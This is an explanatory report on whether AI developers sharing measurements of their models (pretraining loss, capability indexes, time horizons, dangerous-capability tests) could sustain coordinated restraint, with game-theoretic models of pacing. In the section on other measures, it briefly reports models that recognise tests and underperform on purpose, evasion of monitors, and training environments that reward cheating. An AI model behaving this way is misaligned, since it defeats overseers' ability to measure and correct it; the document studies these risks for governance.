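# Whether shared self-measurement of dangerous capabilities could induce restraint among AI developers

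## Why AI developers race and what shared measurement is meant to change

Shared self-measurement means that AI companies test their own models on agreed measures of risk, then publish the results or show them to one another. It became a practical proposal in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each published a curve showing its models' progress in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that labs rarely share such data and offered Anthropic's curve in reply to OpenAI's.

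The proposal rests on the conjecture that if developers can see how close they and their rivals are to dangerous capabilities, they will hold back at points where they would otherwise have pressed on. Judging that conjecture requires knowing why they press on now.

### What a developer loses by slowing alone

Leading AI models are very expensive to train, and developers have little time to recover the cost. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says they have only the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens that period. Ball was complaining about government limits on releases, but the same reasoning applies to a company that delays by choice. Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing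 to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks had just fallen after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

Influence is another reason to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a company can do more to move the industry towards safer practice when it leads, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. Caution can attract staff as well as lose them. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice after those recruits told them so. Karpf (2026) is more sceptical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei deplores and questioning whether the industry should police itself at all.

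Employees of the leading developers described their position in much the same way in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published in July 2026 that had 1,386 signatories by September. Amodei and Kaplan signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. They did not ask any company to slow down at once, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

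Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that is directly relevant to shared measurement. He said the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too.

It is harder to tell how many employees think this way. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted 1,095 signatures against 26,259 staff at the companies he checked, or about 4 percent, with a far higher share among the best-known employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is good evidence of how senior insiders frame the problem, but not of what the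 workforce as a whole believes.

### Holding back, alone or together

Restraint here means delaying, limiting or forgoing a development step that a developer could take and would profit from. A company exercises restraint if it chooses to withhold a finished model with strong hacking skills for three months while customers wait, but not if it waits three months because its chips arrived late. Pacing is the wider policy of deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced capabilities improve, without stopping development. For instance, developers might agree to leave a set interval for safety work between model generations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise says that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

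The fullest account of restraint comes from Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* starts from a model in which each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the range. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition through a dark cave whose walls are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that finds it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

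Shared measurement is meant to reveal danger. Developers most need to find dangerous capabilities, which are model abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Developers look for these abilities with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its best performance. A tester might give the model a program with a hidden security hole, a hacker's usual tools and many attempts, and record whether it gets in. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluates public models for abilities that could speed up AI research itself.

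Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capability levels trigger which safeguards or pauses. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the underlying promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. Nolan reports that OpenAI's framework has a "critical" tier at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls.

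A developer can hold back on its own. It can burn a lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, by spending its head start on safety work, but only until the lead runs out. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, but the developers who stay in go on creating the risk. Either choice invites free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without showing any. If one lab spends three months on safety tests and publishes its findings, a rival can use them and spend the same three months on training.

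This is why there is interest in several developers holding back at once. Both Axios and Martin call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Carlsmith thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is, and offers a model with two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, because your winning is safer and you prefer it. If the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and you may well decide that winning is not worth it.

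That game is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is willing to stay as long as he trusts the others to do so. It calls for conditional cooperation, a willingness to hold back as long as enough others are seen to hold back too. For example, a lab is a conditional cooperator if it would postpone its next large training run when its two nearest rivals showed that they had postponed theirs.

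The effect of shared measurement depends largely on which game the developers are in. In a stag hunt, reliable news that the others are waiting may be enough to persuade a developer to wait too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer could use the same news to get ahead, so something besides information has to change the payoffs. Carlsmith also allows for a worse case, in which a developer does not believe in the danger, will rush whatever the others do, and would not want even a joint slowdown.

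Carlsmith also acknowledges that restraint would postpone the benefits of safe AI, including any lives it would save. He puts each person's ordinary risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, he estimates that another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI (systems whose goals diverge from what their developers intended) by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the early years of a slowdown to meet that threshold easily but is much less sure about decades. A slowdown could also concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, or build up an overhang, meaning progress that accumulates unused under a limit and is released quickly once the limit is lifted.

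### From a measurement to a decision

For shared measurement to produce restraint, several things have to happen in turn.

1. Each developer measures its own models on quantities that bear on the danger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an example, with figures for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. The link fails if a company skips the tests, or if the tests lose their grip on what they are supposed to track. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their full title that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

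2. Outsiders can compare the results. Failure would look like two honest numbers that nobody can rank, perhaps because the companies tested their models on different material. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded this difficulty in the measure he proposed. They add that developers could game it.

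3. Rivals and the public see the results. The link fails when the figures stay inside the company or come out with the important parts missing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Pachocki acknowledged a similar cost when he published OpenAI's curve. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes, he wrote that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

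4. Somebody notices a departure. This takes an agreed level to depart from and some way of catching false or missing reports. A developer that trained past the level on a model it never released would defeat anyone who could test only public models. Amodei's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff.

5. Somebody responds: a rival, a customer, the developer's own employees, a regulator. The plain failure is that everyone reads the figure and carries on as before. A perverse one is that a lab learns from the figures that it is trailing, and speeds up.

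6. Holding back becomes each developer's better choice, given what it expects the others to do. Failure at this point would be a response that is real but too small, such as two weeks of bad press set against several months of sales.

Better metrics help with the items at the top of this list, but even a perfect metric would not change the commercial losses that Ball and Martin describe, which are at the bottom.

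A developer may test its own model, dislike what it finds and hold the model back, regardless of what its rivals can see. In that case, measurement caused the restraint but sharing did not. Anyone who credits sharing has to show that the developer would have acted differently if its rivals could not see the results.

### The comparison with groundwater

AI developers have had little time to try shared measurement. Farmers who share groundwater have had longer. In Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, villagers measured their own wells and pooled the readings. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom counted monitoring among the principles behind shared resources that lasted. An aquifer is a common-pool resource because it is hard to exclude users (anyone with land above it can sink a well) and the water one farmer pumps leaves less for the others.

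| | Groundwater | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What the users share | The aquifer | The safety margin: the gap between what models can do and what people can safely handle |
| What uses it up | Pumping | Advances in capability |
| What the users can read | The water level in a well | A risk metric |
| Who decides | The farmer | The developer |

The comparison with an aquifer has a serious weakness. Every litre pumped from an aquifer leaves one less for all its users. A gain in AI capability benefits the developer first, and the loss everyone shares is a higher chance of disaster. Suppose a new model earns its developer a billion dollars and raises the chance of a disaster that year from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The billion dollars appears in the developer's accounts, but no instrument can measure a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and in about 99 years out of 100 no disaster happens whatever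 the developer chose. The developer may therefore get no warning of the kind a farmer gets when a well starts to fail.

A falling water table is bad news for farmers, but a higher score on a test of a model's research ability is also good news for the developer's investors, even though it indicates greater shared risk. Much of what a model earns also depends on its being ahead of rivals, whereas a farmer's crop doesn't lose its value because a neighbour's is a little better. A developer may therefore have more to gain than a farmer from a rival's restraint, and more to lose by being the first to hold back.

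Even where the comparison holds, "monitoring" can refer to several different activities. Villagers who lower a tape into an observation well learn how much water is left, but not who took the rest. To learn that, they need a meter on each pump. To enforce a rule, somebody must also set a limit and penalize whoever exceeds it, and a village can have excellent meters without doing either. In AI, tests of the best public models partly measure the shared risk, a developer's figures on its own training measure its conduct, and a law that forbids training beyond a set level would be a rule.

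State and conduct are harder to separate for AI than for water. One farm's meter reveals little about the aquifer, but the leading developer's results largely determine where the frontier is, so rivals can learn about both the common danger and their competitor from a single published figure. A rival may be alarmed by the danger or may simply see how far it has to catch up.

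## The measures AI developers have proposed to share

In November 2026, OpenAI published a figure for pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Pretraining loss describes the model at the end of this stage, before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and it gets better at tasks such as writing programs and solving equations.

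### How loss and perplexity work

To measure loss, a developer needs held-out text, meaning text that the model did not see in training. The developer records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

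Suppose a model predicts three tokens in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 percent. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.693. Their average, the loss, is 0.924, which gives a perplexity of 2.52. The model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.52 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

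OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. Its figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Machine-learning researchers normally use natural logarithms, and on that basis perplexity fell from e^0.99, or 2.69, to e^0.76, or 2.14. (If the logarithms were to base 2, the same figures would mean 1.99 and 1.69.)

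The difference of 0.23 in loss, measured in natural logarithms, means that the typical probability on the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent. That gain seems small for the difference in ability between an early chatbot and a research mathematician, but it compounds with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than the earlier one does.

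Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that loss is close to a measure of intelligence. For example, a model that predicts the next line of an unfamiliar program well has probably inferred something about what the program does. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a likely token in fewer bits than a surprising one. Pachocki thinks most modern AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of text.

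According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used its own internal code as the test text. Private code is a sensible choice because it is unlikely to be in training data taken from the internet, but using it means that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

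### The limits Pachocki proposed

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he does not know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of misconduct.

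Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70. A company with a model at 0.72 could sell it and keep improving it with reinforcement learning, but could not pretrain a model to 0.69 until the new monitoring method passed the agreed test. The developers would then set the next limit.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. First, scores are hard to compare across companies. Second, they are not tied to the evaluations a developer could act on, since nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Third, they leave out advances made after pretraining. Fourth, the lowest possible loss is unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle and nobody knows how close the best models are to that limit. On the second difficulty, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces,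 that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

Comparing developers by loss per token is difficult partly because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models find a passage equally predictable, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. That difference comes entirely from how the models split the text, but it is as large as OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to the model that did new mathematics. A common limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic seem much closer to the limit than it is.

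Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. They are probably right that it would be easy, since developers could report loss per character instead. But Davidmanheim also objects that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting to be fair. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the dataset secret, or the text would soon end up in some developer's training data.

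### The acceleration in OpenAI's curve

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, would take a developer nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

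The second line, however, covers less than a year of models, and METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Mowshowitz adds that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this.

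METR expected a real jump in pretraining to appear in indexes that combine many capability tests, but neither its own index nor the one kept by Epoch AI, a research group, bends at that point. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for instance by reasoning at length before answering. Progress of that kind could raise test scores with little change in loss, and OpenAI's models may have relied on it more in some years than in others. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

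gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller account that deserves to be taken seriously. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power more or less at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, much of the steep line is catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. gw calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. A rival could come to the same view from 13 numbers and some public remarks.

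### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's reply on 4 December included Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. OpenAI now knows that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on overall capability.

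Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also explains in his post that the two companies' curves can't be placed on one scale, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. According to Techkoll, METR compared the shapes and found that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

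As the basis for a limit, loss has three drawbacks in Kaplan's view. The most important is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates his examples, which set loss beside Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
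| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Their loss is almost identical to GPT-4o's, but their index scores are 15.5 and 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but was less capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

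Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph before Kaplan replied. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart and differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap in a loss limit by comparing reasoning models that anyone can download and that had the same loss but different dates. Their capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect may be smaller still, because the models studied come from a period when developers could also improve their pretraining. Under a limit, developers would shift money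 and staff from pretraining to improvements that don't lower loss.

That shift worries Kaplan for a second reason. Reinforcement learning uses training environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result, and a badly built environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If developers could not compete on pretraining, they might rely on reinforcement learning, which is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people did not intend.

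Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. A company close to a limit would want a bad result, whereas the usual worry about test scores is that companies want good ones to advertise.

All three objections are sound against a limit on loss alone. They are weaker against Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan's suggestions largely specify what those other measurements could be. He would also track a model's overall capability once all its training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure bears on what he most wants to prevent, which is AI systems speeding up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. The Rupture Brief observes that Kaplan also suggests embedding evaluators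 in the companies, whereas OpenAI's essays include no outside checks.

### Other things developers could measure

A shared measure should be comparable across companies, hard to manipulate, available early enough to act on, and informative about danger. None of the proposed measures meets all four criteria well.

Capability indexes combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty. In the usual form of this method, a model with capability C is expected to score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half of it right. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, Epoch can use the shared test to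 put both models on one scale.

Such an index picks up progress that loss misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in that period. But comparing developers' scores depends on their using the same tests. Anthropic built its internal index from Epoch's, adding hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and a reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that too few tests link the two sets for their scores to be compared directly. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about two-thirds as wide as the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, so a developer near a limit could easily dispute whether it had crossed it.

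METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, and models then attempt the same tasks. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. That figure is how long the task would take a person, and a model may finish it far sooner.

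METR runs the tests itself, so companies have less room to choose flattering or unflattering conditions. Long software tasks are also clearly relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. But at that rate of doubling, a six-month-old result understates the horizon by a factor of about three. Properly testing a model with a 27-hour horizon also requires tasks that take people several days, and people willing to do them. And an update on public models cannot cover one like Anthropic's November model, which the company could already use.

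Of the proposed measures, tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring the harm itself. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. Developers with safety frameworks can decide in advance how large a difference would be intolerable. But trials with human volunteers are slow, and companies that use different novices and different simulations will have trouble comparing their results. Weak effort in testing can also make a model look safer than it is. And the tests can find only what someone has thought to look for, which is why Pachocki wants a general measure as well.

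Measures of how much AI contributes to AI research track a process that people might lose control of. Anthropic published its figures on research, oversight and computing power in September 2026. Wheatley (2026) explains the reasoning in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. As AI takes over more of the research, people may understand less of what they are building. Agents hand work to other agents, and at some point AI may go from collaborating with researchers to making consequential decisions, such as which line of research to pursue. Computing power matters because how a company allocates it reveals the company's priorities.

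A company can collect such figures continuously, without waiting for a finished model, but figures from different companies are hard to compare. Two companies could easily disagree about whether an AI agent that writes all the code for an experiment has performed the research or only assisted with it. Even with access to internal evidence at Anthropic, METR found that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

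Computing power is easier to count, and Anthropic considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, but it is a poor guide to capability on its own. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that people often overestimate the amount. Mowshowitz quoted a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

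Some models recognise when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase and the main existing methods of auditing a model's behaviour to deteriorate. A model that detects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or do worse on purpose, so even an honest company could record a false result. Loss is less exposed to this problem because it depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed text, measured before later training has shaped the model's behaviour. The most exposed measure is one Kaplan wants to add, of how well a model can evade monitors, because a model that is very good at this may also be good at hiding the ability from testers.

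| Measure | Comparable between companies | Hard to game | Timely | Tied to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Only in slope, without a shared test text | No | Yes, before later training begins | Loosely |
| Capability index | If everyone takes the same tests | Partly | After training | Loosely |
| Time horizon | Yes, when METR runs the tests | Partly | Late for unreleased models | Fairly closely, for automated research |
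| Dangerous-capability tests | Poorly | Partly; weak effort hides ability | Slow when they need human trials | Directly |
| AI's share of AI research | Poorly, without common definitions | Depends on access to company records | Yes | Closely, for recursive self-improvement |
| Computing power | Fairly well | Better than the others, with inspection | Yes | Indirectly |

### Whether a flawed limit is worth adopting

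Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea in which developers would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

Larsen and colleagues take seriously the risk that developers would game the measure. Loss averages over every token, so a highly capable model can score badly because of some trivial feature of the text. Auditors could check the training methods and data for attempts to exploit this, and could give a suspect model some extra training to bring out hidden ability. Honest disputes would be harder to settle, since a company might change its training objective for good scientific reasons and raise its perplexity as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues expect that outsiders would notice flagrant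 cheating and that developers could amend the standard as they learned.

Their other main concern is overhang. A limit on training runs does not stop research into better training methods, so unused discoveries would accumulate. If research continued at METR's recent slope of 0.156 a year during a one-year limit at 0.76, a developer could in principle train a model at about 0.60 when the limit ended. The developer would skip the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new capabilities, and no one would have studied a model there. Someone might also steal the discoveries during the limit and use them immediately.

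Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI has this defect. If companies move computing power away from capability research, they can move it back, and if they delay releases, they accumulate stronger models internally. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time did good. Developers might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. This is a reasonable defence of a limit that holds, but a weaker defence of one that a company might abandon after six months. The group would prefer to restrict progress in training methods as well.

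They are less confident about reinforcement learning. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add further limits.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, raised a problem with Pachocki's milestone that better metrics would not solve. He argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Developers who had agreed on a number at which to stop could still disagree about whether they had enough evidence to resume, with billions of dollars at stake. Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on having a reasonable third party adjudicate, and note that Pachocki's post does not specify one.

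An earlier scheme used dangerous capabilities as the trigger. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
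4. Developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered versions of coordinated pausing that relied on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a common auditor or the law. Every version requires companies to share results, because one company's discovery stops the others. Under Pachocki's limits, each company would instead compare its own loss with a number agreed beforehand, and would need its rivals' figures mainly to check that they were keeping to the agreement. Coordinated pausing is also more demanding for the company that makes the discovery, which has to report a result that will halt its own work. A company that would rather not pause therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly.

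## What game theory says about rivals who can see each other's progress

However developers measure an agreed limit, each has a reason to exceed it while the others comply. Game theory models differ on whether sharing measurements would weaken that temptation. When developers interact repeatedly, seeing each other's progress lets them retaliate against cheating, which can deter it. In some models of a single race, however, seeing each other's progress leads closely matched rivals to cut corners on safety.

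### How early detection can sustain restraint

Suppose two developers choose every month whether to hold back or race. Each earns R in a month when both hold back and P when both race, and a developer that races alone earns T. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P. A payoff next month is worth a fraction d (the discount factor) of the same payoff today, and a payoff in two months is worth d² as much. Both developers follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each holds back until it learns that the other has raced, then races for good. Each learns that the other has raced k months after it happens.

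A developer that always holds back earns

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

One that defects earns T for k months and P in every month after that:

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k P / (1 − d)

Holding back is stable if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is the monthly gain from cheating unnoticed, T − R, divided by the monthly drop in income once the rival finds out, T − P.

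If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. When d is 0.9, the developers can tolerate a lag of six months, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not seven, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Holding back forever is worth 30 in total, while defecting is worth 28.7 if the rival takes six months to notice and 30.9 if it takes seven. When d is 0.7, the longest tolerable lag is one month, because 0.7² is 0.49.

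Shared measurement shortens the lag k. A rival that can test only released models may not learn of a secret training run until the result goes on sale, but monthly figures on internal models would reveal it much sooner. Measurement does not change the prize for getting ahead. If a few months' lead lets a developer automate its research and pull away, T rises, and at T = 7 the tolerable lag falls from six months to three. The prospect of a decisive lead also lowers d, because the race may be over before anyone can retaliate. A developer that discounts at 0.9 a month but sees a 22 percent chance each month that the race will end has an effective d of about 0.7, and can tolerate a lag of only one month instead of six.

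News about the danger itself has the opposite effect. If test results convinced both developers that an open race was riskier than they had thought, lowering P from 1 to 0, the tolerable lag would rise to eight months. If they feared the danger so much that T fell below R, they would be in the stag hunt described earlier, and holding back would be stable at any lag.

Even then, meeting the condition means only that restraint can last once it has started. If each developer expects the other to race, racing is each one's best reply, no matter how good the monitoring is.

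*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. Two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means staying level with the threshold. If the risk is low, the profits from growth outweigh it, and the firms will not sustain pacing, however open they are. If the risk is high enough, pacing can last however slowly the firms learn of each other's progress. At risk levels in between, pacing lasts only if each firm learns of the other's internal progress soon enough.

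The condition above applies in the intermediate case. With profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and a constant risk whenever the leader is above the threshold, their formula rules out pacing if the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time and allows it at any lag once the risk reaches 1.0. The longest tolerable lag is about 0.27 units of time at a risk of 0.75, and about 0.61 at a risk of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms that take the danger more seriously can make do with slower monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag.

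The two firms in the model have two advantages over real ones. First, both know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Nobody knows this for AI, and people in laboratory experiments hold back much less when they are unsure where the danger begins. Second, the firms' information about each other is always accurate, although it arrives late.

### False alarms and pooled figures

Monitoring is imperfect, and its errors can do harm even when nobody cheats. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more than its share, or only that customers bought less. If the members ignored low prices, all of them would cheat, so a price below a certain level has to set off a price war. This stops the cheating, but price wars still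 break out when demand is weak. The members must then fight even if they are fairly sure that everyone was honest, because otherwise the threat of a price war would not deter cheating.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, d is 0.9, and monitoring catches every defection within a month but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the months in which both developers hold back. If every alarm starts a permanent race, the value of restraint falls from 30 to 23.8. If every alarm starts a two-month race instead, the value falls only to 28.4. Two months of racing would be enough to deter cheating, but one month would be too short.

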